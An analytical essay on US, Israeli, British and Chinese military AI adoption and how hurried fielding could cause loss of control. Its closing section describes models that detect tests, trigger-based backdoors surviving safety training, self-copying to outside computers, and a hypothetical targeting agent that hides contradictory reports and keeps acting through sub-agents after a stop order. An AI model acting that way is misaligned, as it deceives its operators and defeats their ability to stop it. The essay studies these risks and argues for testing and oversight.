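Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single vendors, and he rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. The new policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

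On adoption, the memorandum requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Trump gave them 120 days to change their purchasing so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly. The one-month deadline for new models that War on the Rocks attributes to the memorandum does not appear there and comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

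Assurance gets more careful treatment than it did in January. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Testers can work from these definitions, whereas Hegseth had left "imperfect alignment" undefined.

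Trump also set a 120-day deadline for a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, to be written by the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and intercepts foreign communications. The NSA director and the director of national intelligence had the same period to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum names the responsible officials, so War on the Rocks is slightly too harsh in complaining that it names no office for assurance. But the memorandum creates no standing body to run the tests and, as War on the Rocks also notes, provides no money for them. An AI test range and research on controllability both depend on money that Congress has yet to provide.

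Choosing the NSA may also tilt the work toward security. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which are the standard goals of cybersecurity. A model that meets all three can still recommend the wrong building as a target. The memorandum does not mention the operational test office.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that the policy assumes speed and safety can proceed in parallel. That can work only with enough testers to keep up, and adoption already had funds, deadlines and monthly reports when Trump signed the memorandum. The memorandum set a due date for the assurance strategy but did not require systems to wait for it before being fielded.

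Supporters of the memorandum include ARI. Its president, Brad Carson, called it an important step and praised its attention to technical talent, testing and secure computing (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The accountability pillar forbids unauthorized or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for compliance, but it creates no special body to enforce this. It would also permit lawful, authorized surveillance, where Anthropic's limit would have gone further.

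### What vendors may no longer do

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or critical missions, but must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

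The rule on changes would help safety, because commanders would know which version was running and testers could compare a new version with the old one before units received it. But it would also delay urgent corrections. If a developer discovered that its model misread a common type of map, it could not send out a fix right away, and the department would need people ready to assess the fix at short notice. Even a short delay could matter, as it did in 1991, when corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers there.

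The termination clause is more worrying. War on the Rocks argues that it rewards vendors that impose fewer limits while the department cannot independently check what any of them deliver. The article also describes problems with leaving such policy to private companies. A developer's restrictions are a poor substitute for public rules, because the company can change them and outsiders may not know what they are. But if officials remove them before government testing is ready, neither safeguard is in place. Small vendors with little other business would find it hardest to object.

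### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement for the 2023 version. Delay is a simpler explanation than a classified or unannounced revision, though either is possible. According to War on the Rocks, the department had also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the January strategy's projects.

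The order does not say whether the new rules should be looser or stricter. It asks for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Small Wars Journal guessed that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a person involved in lethal decisions. A week before Trump signed the order, Vice President JD Vance spoke publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons. Law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), warned that the revision could radically change American policy.

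Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy could endanger American and allied troops, and he asked what would reduce the risk if the department shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the existing reviews.

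Experts also disagree about how much to change the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating them over rewriting them completely. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes going further by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right, even if separate drones or missiles do the damage.

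That change would close only part of the gap that the Iran campaign exposed. If Maven and Claude together counted as a weapon system, they would have to undergo the realistic testing that the directive requires. But as long as officers chose each target from the list, the combination would probably be semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. An officer who approved a thousand entries a day would meet the definition just as well as one who approved ten, unless the new directive also set a standard for how much checking a human decision requires.

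## How deep adoption went in the United States, Israel, Britain and China

In the Iran campaign, one American headquarters relied heavily on AI for one kind of work. To judge whether that was typical, it helps to separate use from dependence, which official figures tend to blur. People use a tool when they log in to it or take it on a mission. They depend on it when they could no longer do the same work at the same pace without it, because the staff who used to do that work have left or can no longer keep up with the workload. A military can therefore report heavy use while depending on AI very little.

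### What slows the American military

The fullest recent argument that the American military has been slow to adopt AI is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in August. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defense industry, universities and the Ukrainian forces. He found that the military's AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the pace of strikes on Iran, but he argues that they neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights.

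Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucratic process, politics, industry, testing, fitting new equipment into units, and human oversight of missions. He uses autonomous drones as his example because they face all eight.

Drones in Ukraine need far more human involvement than talk of "killer robots" suggests. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, and every one needs at least one pilot. Steckler cites a finding by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. But the best object-recognition models that fit on a small drone perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which an army so short of soldiers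 would be unlikely to do if software could replace them.

Steckler's account of the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones is more revealing about bureaucracy. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force flew drones alongside Apaches, and the commander of its aviation brigade said missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. In 2014 the Army began putting the two under one command, mainly to make up for scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. The pilots were also already too busy to troubleshoot the link to it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat.

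The Army kept the program until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and published papers praising the concept as late as 2024, months after announcing that the program would end. The Shadow was an old reconnaissance drone, not an AI system, but an adoption target creates the same incentives. Superiors rewarded units for taking part, junior leaders had no good way to report that the equipment was useless, and the official record showed success. Steckler's criticism is more credible because his own unit benefited.

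The program also supports the prediction that a service will resist technology that threatens its established roles. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center dismissed calls for more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

Some of the delay comes from Congress. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on a drone better suited to electronic warfare, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the move. When Shanahan sought money for the Pentagon's first AI center, a House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of how he would spend it. He needed room to experiment, but legislators have little control over what they are buying when they approve an open-ended request.

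Units can also refuse a system after the Pentagon has bought it. During the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler presents this as evidence that training and doctrine had not kept up. Postponing the update may also have been good judgment, since a crew under missile attack had little chance to learn how the new software might fail.

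The bureaucracy can move quickly when a design is already proven. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build an attack drone based on Iran's Shahed. American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

Steckler would keep testing and human accountability for the use of force, but he would modernize both and hire more testers. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that fails. That works for a cheap drone whose pilot can see when it goes wrong. In Steckler's historical examples, both haste and delay led to deaths. The B-29 bomber was rushed into production before testing was complete, and more of the aircraft were lost to engine problems than to the enemy. Slow delivery of mine-resistant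 vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to the deaths of hundreds of American troops.

The study's main limitation is its focus on drones, which need factories, batteries, airspace and trained crews. Steckler acknowledges that software is simpler to build and spread. GenAI.mil, for example, gained its first million users in about two months. His evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that the military is slow to adopt autonomous machines than for the claim that it is slow to adopt AI.

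### Plummer's case for waiting

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official now at ARI, argued in *The Case for Caution* (2025) that the military should not yet reorganize itself around AI. Writing three weeks before Hegseth's strategy appeared, he suggested that the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach might have saved it "from its own enthusiasm", even if that approach came mostly from inertia.

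His main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. Army leaders believed that small nuclear weapons would decide the next war, so they replaced regiments with five "battle groups" per division that could spread out and survive a nuclear strike. The weapons proved politically unusable. The groups were too small for prolonged fighting, and the change took nearly a decade, during which the Army was less ready for its actual missions. In the early 2000s the Army redesigned its units again, this time for a planned family of automated vehicles called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and the Army canceled the program after spending tens of billions of dollars.

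Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI aggressively in intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, and to replace the outdated computer systems that cannot safely host advanced models. He would require an independent team to try to break any AI system before it could help select or attack targets. In one test, Marines hid in a cardboard box as they advanced on an autonomous weapon system, and its sensors did not detect them. He argues that the defense secretary should delay proposals to build new formations around such tools until operators trust them.

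Plummer's history is selective, because he mostly chose reorganizations that failed. The US Navy built a carrier force in the 1920s and 1930s, when aircraft were still fragile and short-ranged, and it would have been in serious trouble in 1942 if it had waited for proof. His test of "revolutionary confidence" would probably have rejected the carrier force too.

The larger problem is that AI can change the use of force without any reorganization. About two months after his article appeared, Central Command used Claude to help rank targets, inside an existing headquarters and on a digital map it already had. Only his demand for independent testing addresses this problem.

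Hegseth has since chosen to reorganize and plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo published on December 3 calls for officials to choose a proposed leader by early January and to ask Congress for special powers to buy equipment. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signaled trouble for the plan. Congress may impose the delay that Plummer asked the defense secretary for.

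### What the pace-setting projects delivered

The Pentagon missed its July deadline for showing first results from the January strategy's seven projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* in War on the Rocks. The article warned that without more capacity to test and support AI, adoption would not spread beyond a few early-adopter offices.

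At least two projects had made some public progress by then. On June 25, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to use AI agents in battle management. The chief AI office leads it with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command, and the first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", MeriTalk reported. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds, according to Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

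The Pentagon promised that people would keep authority over targeting decisions and that the network would undergo rigorous testing. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". The announcement included no figures on how many people were using the network or how often its options were wrong, so it is evidence that the network was launched, not that it was adopted. If the network works as described, commanders will receive options much faster than anyone can check the intelligence behind them. The number of options officers reject, and how long they spend on each, would show whether they have much authority in practice.

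The other project is Swarm Forge. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the chief AI office had chosen 25 companies from 133 submissions to test autonomous systems with military operators at an event in Florida from June 22 to 26. If the event went ahead, it came close to what Hegseth had asked of Swarm Forge, and the charge of a missed deadline would apply to the projects as a group but not to every one of them.

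War on the Rocks attributes the trouble to a lack of capacity. Security clearances for new engineers take most of a year. Accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes 6 to 18 months, and can take more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. The department often cannot train models on its own operational data because its contracts do not give it the rights. A board that waives rules can do little about a shortage of engineers or contracts that lack data rights.

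The results that officials describe in most detail come from small teams working beside the people who need the tool. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain's team built an agent in a tent with the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for security at the soccer World Cup, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The captain leads the team that built both agents, and he gave no error rates. Still, a measured saving on a specific task is better evidence of useful adoption than the department's number of AI users, which ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael’s 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026) says has grown nearly twentyfold.

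Army Cyber Command has gone further. In April it began developing agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and by October it was planning the agent equivalent of an entire cyber protection team. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people check all of the agents' work and that the command will let an agent act alone only after it performs well under supervision, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Of the American efforts described here, this is the most careful route to dependence on AI. Once the agents produce more work than the staff can check, the command will have to slow them down or stop checking everything.

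Claude's removal from classified networks gives a rough measure of how much the military depends on AI. The Pentagon had ordered the removal to be complete by September 2, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11 it was still preparing to move the remaining classified work by October. The military evidently could not drop the model immediately, even under orders from the defense secretary. But it expected to replace Claude with other suppliers' models in about seven months, which suggests that it depends more on having a frontier model than on having Claude in particular.

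Outsiders now find it harder to follow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. On Trump's orders, its chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had provided.

### Israel's demand for targets

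The Israeli army is the clearest case of pressure to produce targets. Its air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza. In 2019 the army created a division that used AI to help generate them faster. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, later told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the war of May 2021, its new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

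The Israeli army has openly described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to strike. A second system, Lavender, is much more controversial because it marks people. For *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

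According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then let units act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers also said superiors kept demanding more targets.

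One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 770 shifts. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have had no real connection to a militant group, though the army did not strike everyone it had marked.

The error rate may have been higher. Officers told Abraham that the number of names depended on how high a score the army required, and that commanders sometimes lowered the threshold. Lowering it adds people whose links to militants look weaker, so more of the added names are likely to be wrong. A check of the early names would not have measured that. The check also covered whether a person belonged to a militant group, but not whether he was at home when the bomb fell.

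The army disputes this account, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous, and +972 Magazine, which published the article with the Hebrew site Local Call, is a strong critic of the war. The Guardian's parallel report relied on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

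Both accounts describe software that presents analysts with names to check. They disagree about whether the analysts actually checked them, and the army could help settle the question by releasing records of how long reviews took and how often analysts rejected a name. Figures from Kochavi, the army's own former commander, show that the army could already produce targets at a very high rate before the war.

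Israel was responding to an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and commanders wanted to hit Hamas quickly, so budget rivalry explains little of its adoption of AI. But the army had built its target-production system in peacetime, to solve what it had defined as a shortage of targets, and defining the problem that way rewards producing more of them.

### Britain's 2027 deadline

Britain has set an ambitious date with much less already in place. The government's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" in 2027, and ministers promised more than £1 billion for it. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. For example, a ship's radar might detect a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation might deal with it. The American services pursued the same goal through three separate networks, but Britain planned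 a single web from the start.

Parliament had already questioned whether the Ministry of Defence could do this kind of work. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons criticized the ministry's procurement as overly bureaucratic and short of expertise in software and data. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee's report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and its actions, as well as weaknesses in digital infrastructure, data and skills. The committee also said that smaller companies found the ministry hard to work with. The government had little time to fix any of these problems before it announced the 2027 date about five months later.

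The British Army has moved quickly on a smaller scale. Its Project Asgard connected drones, sensors and AI software to speed up strikes, and soldiers took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, a few months after the first contracts. The exercise involved only selected units, which is far short of a network for all the services.

A fixed deadline and a staff shortage usually push a ministry toward buying a finished product. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir, whose Maven software the Americans use. That could make the deadline easier to meet, but Britain would then depend on a foreign supplier before it had enough of its own experts to judge the software. So far the British case supports critics who say adoption is too slow, because Britain has lacked capacity and its deadline did not create any.

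### China's goals and its officers' doubts

China's central leadership has directed the People's Liberation Army to meet a first set of modernization goals by 2027, its hundredth anniversary, to largely complete its modernization by 2035, and to become a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. The 2027 goals include faster progress toward "intelligentized" warfare, the official term for combat built around AI.

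In China, spending on military AI followed the slogans. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The contracts show what the military ordered, but not whether units trusted or used the equipment.

Chinese military writers have expressed doubts about AI in their own journals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of these articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried that the military had too little useful combat data, that sensors and networks would fail or come under attack in wartime, and that testing methods were inadequate. They also doubted that commanders could rely on systems whose reasoning they could not follow. The PLA Daily, the military's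 newspaper, has published commentaries insisting that AI should assist commanders, not replace them.

These concerns closely resemble JASON's warning to the Pentagon in 2017. They weaken the argument that America must hurry because China has no such scruples. A skeptical journal article shows that officers can raise technical doubts publicly without rejecting the party's goals. It does not prove that the military is cautious in practice, since the writer may have wanted a larger research budget, and generals under pressure to meet the 2027 date can ignore journals.

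Emil Michael's suggestion that China's leaders might use AI to replace officers they don't trust has some basis. The Chinese military has long criticized its own commanders with the slogan "five incapables", which includes being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who believe that may see decision-making software as a remedy. The same distrust makes official progress reports unreliable. The party removed the top commanders of its missile force in 2023 and expelled two former defense ministers for corruption in 2024, so it has had recent reason to doubt what senior officers told it.

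China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its AI has not been tested in war as Maven was in Ukraine and Iran. But China may be good at exploiting other countries' dependence on AI. Steckler notes reports that it trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and attacking weaknesses in its algorithms.

### Why some units came to depend on AI

The table compares the cases by how much urgent work was waiting for the tool and whether users could easily put it aside.

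| Case | Urgent work waiting | Could users set it aside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2026 | A list of about 1,000 targets in a day | Only by slowing the campaign | Dependence |
| Israeli army, from 2023 | Constant demand for new targets | Only by producing fewer | Dependence, on officers' accounts that the army disputes |
| Army Cyber Command | Daily defense of networks | Yes, while people still check everything | Growing use |
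| GenAI.mil | Routine drafting and paperwork | Yes | Wide but mostly occasional use |
| Apache and Shadow | Little that Apaches could not do alone | Yes, and some units did | Reported use |
| British targeting web | None by its 2025 launch | Not yet fielded then | A goal |
| Chinese military | No recent war | Unknown | Goals and contracts |

The strongest condition for deep adoption is a workload larger than the staff can handle. Once commanders had planned a campaign around hundreds of strikes a day, they could not return to older methods without changing the campaign. No such workload existed for the Shadow, so crews who disliked it lost nothing by leaving it at home.

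Commanders also needed the data and software before the crisis, because without them even a strong order from the top mostly produces plans and demonstrations. Israel had spent years collecting intelligence on Gaza, and Central Command added Claude to a map that soldiers had been improving since 2020. Britain's committees found that the ministry lacked the necessary data and software, and Chinese writers say much the same about their own forces.

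The depth of adoption also depends on what superiors measure. An office can raise its number of logins without changing how it works, and an aviation unit can report that it trains with a drone it would rather not fly. But a headquarters that must deliver hundreds of new targets every day has to rely on the software, because its staff could not produce that many by hand. Measuring output therefore creates dependence more reliably than counting users does, though neither measure shows whether the targets were right.

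In both cases of deep dependence, existing headquarters added software to work they already did, so no pilots or regiments had to give up their role first. That fits the theory that organizations accept tools that leave established jobs alone, but war explains the timing better than budget rivalry does. Peacetime pressure mattered earlier, when officials built Maven and Israel's target systems and prepared them to expand.

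Steckler recommends anonymous channels for troops to report failing equipment. Such reports could have exposed the Shadow's problems years before the Army gave up on it. They would be less useful in a targeting cell, where officers may never learn which of their approvals were wrong, so investigators would also have to check a sample of past strikes.

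## How hurried fielding could lead to loss of control

A headquarters that depends on AI still controls it as long as staff can find and correct its errors and switch it off. Many researchers who worry about losing this control look first at the companies that build the models. Others think an army could lose control through its own habits, even with a good model.

### The case for looking at the developer

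On the developer-focused view, people lose control of an AI system when it pursues a goal they did not intend and is capable enough to keep pursuing it. A model acquires its goals when developers train it, and customers can do little to change them afterward, so the remedy is for developers to train models better and evaluate them more thoroughly before release.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability in military AI. An unreliable targeting program improves as its developers make it more capable, but a program that has learned to look for the wrong things only gets better at finding them. A misaligned program may also pass its tests. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course.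 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. Its good performance in training had hidden that it had learned the wrong goal.

Language models are even harder to test because they can often recognize a test. In some evaluations of misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be facing a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic's researchers have also trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and the behavior survived later safety training.

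If developers struggle to find such faults in their own models, military testers who receive only the finished product are unlikely to do better. In the worst case, a model could copy itself to outside computers, where the military could not switch it off.

This argument is persuasive about where a model's goals come from. But to do harm, a model also needs access and authority, which the customer grants. CNAS warns that as models improve, agencies will feel growing pressure to give them more data, links to command systems and direct internet access.

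### Five links between a deadline and a loss of control

The organizational route to loss of control starts with a deadline. An organization chooses a system that can arrive on time, tests it briefly, and gives it more authority as long as nothing seems to go wrong. Its staff come to trust the system without good evidence. By the time someone finds a serious fault, so many budgets and careers depend on the system that nobody can easily withdraw it.

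Deadlines have a well-documented influence on which systems defense organizations select, from Replicator's hurried first choices to Hegseth's 30-day limit for new models. In a personal article, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan notes that Hegseth's order to speed up AI has no private-sector equivalent.

The department may also prefer models that refuse fewer requests, and it reportedly asked OpenAI for one (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). An artillery unit has a good reason to want this, since it needs a model that will discuss explosives. But the Pentagon does not always hurry. It approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security testing mostly checks whether a tool will leak data or let in intruders,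 so it provides little evidence about whether the answers are right.

Congress's auditors documented the cuts to the test office and the vacancies in the responsible-AI team, which is strong evidence that testing capacity is limited. But outsiders have no test results for the language models now in military use, so they can't tell whether testing missed a serious fault.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, give a useful standard for how much testing is enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, set out the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. Each level limits how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. The command that stops an AI agent is such a function. By the rule of three, testers would need the following number of trials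 without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a stop command reaches each level:

| Safety integrity level | Stop command may fail at most | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 time in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A computer could run most of these trials, so they would take much less time than testing an agent's judgment about targets. They would have to include awkward cases, such as an agent that has already handed part of its work to other agents.

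The growing authority of military AI is partly documented. Maven moved from counting cars to helping choose targets, and Army Cyber Command is planning a team of agents. But the department has not published what the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may do without approval. Suppliers set some limits. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

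Government agencies already have programs to catch employees who misuse their access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside an agency could do the same kinds of harm as a disloyal employee, and that those programs have not adapted to this risk. An agent that can read a commander's files and send messages in his name has more access than many of his staff.

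The best real example of trust without evidence comes from the spring of 2026, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly flagged it as carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes this account to the Department of War. The outlet is partisan, and the executive it interviews sells a competing product. But Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group on technology and security, told the same reporter that public reports pointed to an analyst who had used a chatbot not designed for targeting.

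The boarding did not happen, so somebody evidently caught the mistake. The case shows that a chatbot's error can travel a long way up a chain of command, but not how often this happens, because a wrong report that leads to nothing seldom becomes news. Laboratory experiments on automation bias make it likely that people defer too much to automated systems, but there is no published record of how often officers reject the recommendations they receive.

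The evidence is weakest on withdrawal. The Army was slow to drop the Shadow drone, but Claude is a closer example because, unlike the Shadow, it is an AI system. Fortune reported that in March 2026 Emil Michael publicly warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose, while American forces kept using Claude against Iran during a six-month phase-out. If Michael took the danger seriously, the military kept using a tool it distrusted because it needed it for the war. But his warning may have been a bargaining argument.

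The needs of the campaign explain the delay better than career interests do. No public case shows officials keeping an AI system they knew was unsafe in order to protect a budget or a promotion.

These examples come from different programs, and nobody has documented all five links in one system. That is less reassuring if the links tend to occur together. If each link affected half of the department's 378 uses of AI, a share chosen only for illustration, and the links were independent, all five would coincide in about 3 percent of the uses, or 12 systems. The links are probably not independent, because one deadline can shorten both the selection and the testing, and staff who never saw a test report have no particular reason to doubt the tool. The number could then be much higher than 12, although most of the 378 probably have no authority over anything dangerous.

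### One targeting agent with two different models

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters fields an AI agent to read intelligence reports, rank targets and draft strike orders for officers to approve. It chose the agent because the supplier could deliver within 30 days. Testers had time to run it only on the records of one past exercise.

Suppose first that the model is well aligned, so it reliably tries to do what the officers intend. In the new theater, 4 percent of its recommendations are wrong because the files contain outdated records of how buildings are used. The model records its uncertainty in a note, but officers see only a score on their display. At 1,000 targets a day, 40 are wrong. Hardly anyone learns of these errors, officers reject few recommendations, and after a month the commander lets the agent order surveillance flights by itself. Some analysts move to other posts.

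Eventually an investigator traces a bad strike to an old record. The agent stops when staff tell it to, and it helps them look for other outdated files. But the headquarters can no longer produce 1,000 targets a day by hand, and the commander has promised that pace to his superiors. He suspends the agent for one category of target and keeps using it for the rest. His staff could still stop it completely if they slowed the campaign, but they put off that decision.

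A small check would have exposed the problem in the first days. If analysts had independently rechecked 100 random targets, the chance of finding no errors would have been below 2 percent. With only 20 targets, it would have been 44 percent (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times).

Now suppose the headquarters follows the same steps with a misaligned model. Its developer trained it on officers' decisions in past exercises, and it learned to propose whatever officers approve. In an exercise, this is nearly the same as proposing valid targets, since reviewers have time and the organizers know the right answers. In a real campaign, tired officers approve a proposed target fastest when it looks familiar and carries no warnings. The agent therefore starts to leave out reports that contradict its recommendations. Officers reject fewer recommendations, and their superiors take this as improvement.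 When an update makes the agent more capable, it becomes more skillful at leaving out contradictory reports.

Rechecking 100 random targets helps less if the agent also supplies the evidence that the analysts use. The commander widens the agent's authority as before. When the staff finally order it to stop, the main display confirms the order, but other agents that have taken over some of its tasks keep sending out flights. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, describes a similar failure in an invented logistics system. It points out that the staff have lost control of the operation whether or not anyone can prove that the machine meant to disobey.

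Alignment made a great difference to the outcome. The headquarters with the aligned model made a bad mistake that it could still reverse, while the headquarters with the misaligned model could not stop its own flights. But in both cases the organization's choices gave the model its authority, and the same precautions would have limited the damage, especially keeping enough analysts to do the work by hand and giving them evidence that the agent could not edit.

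CNAS recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A team gets the access the model would have, such as email accounts and code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another.

An agent is harder to stop at the front than in a headquarters. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026), Owen Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Under those conditions, a drone with its own agent on board might never receive an order to stop.

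### Where researchers disagree

Sullivan comes closest to an organizational explanation. He argues that the forces that slow down new technology in civilian life work poorly in the military. A company that rushes out a bad product loses money or gets sued, but the harm from military failures falls on taxpayers and civilians in the war zone. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how well a system worked, and military officials have reasons to call an uncertain result a success.

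His most original point is that if AI finds many more lawful targets, civilian deaths could rise greatly without any single strike breaking the law of war's limit on civilian harm. The law prohibits a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it does not add up the harm from all strikes.

Sullivan overstates the speed of adoption when he says military AI is in a full sprint. Steckler found that autonomous drones are spreading slowly. The military also suffers from some of its own failures, since a bad weapon can kill the soldiers who use it. Sullivan's argument applies better to headquarters software, where the people who approve a recommendation are usually far from its effects.

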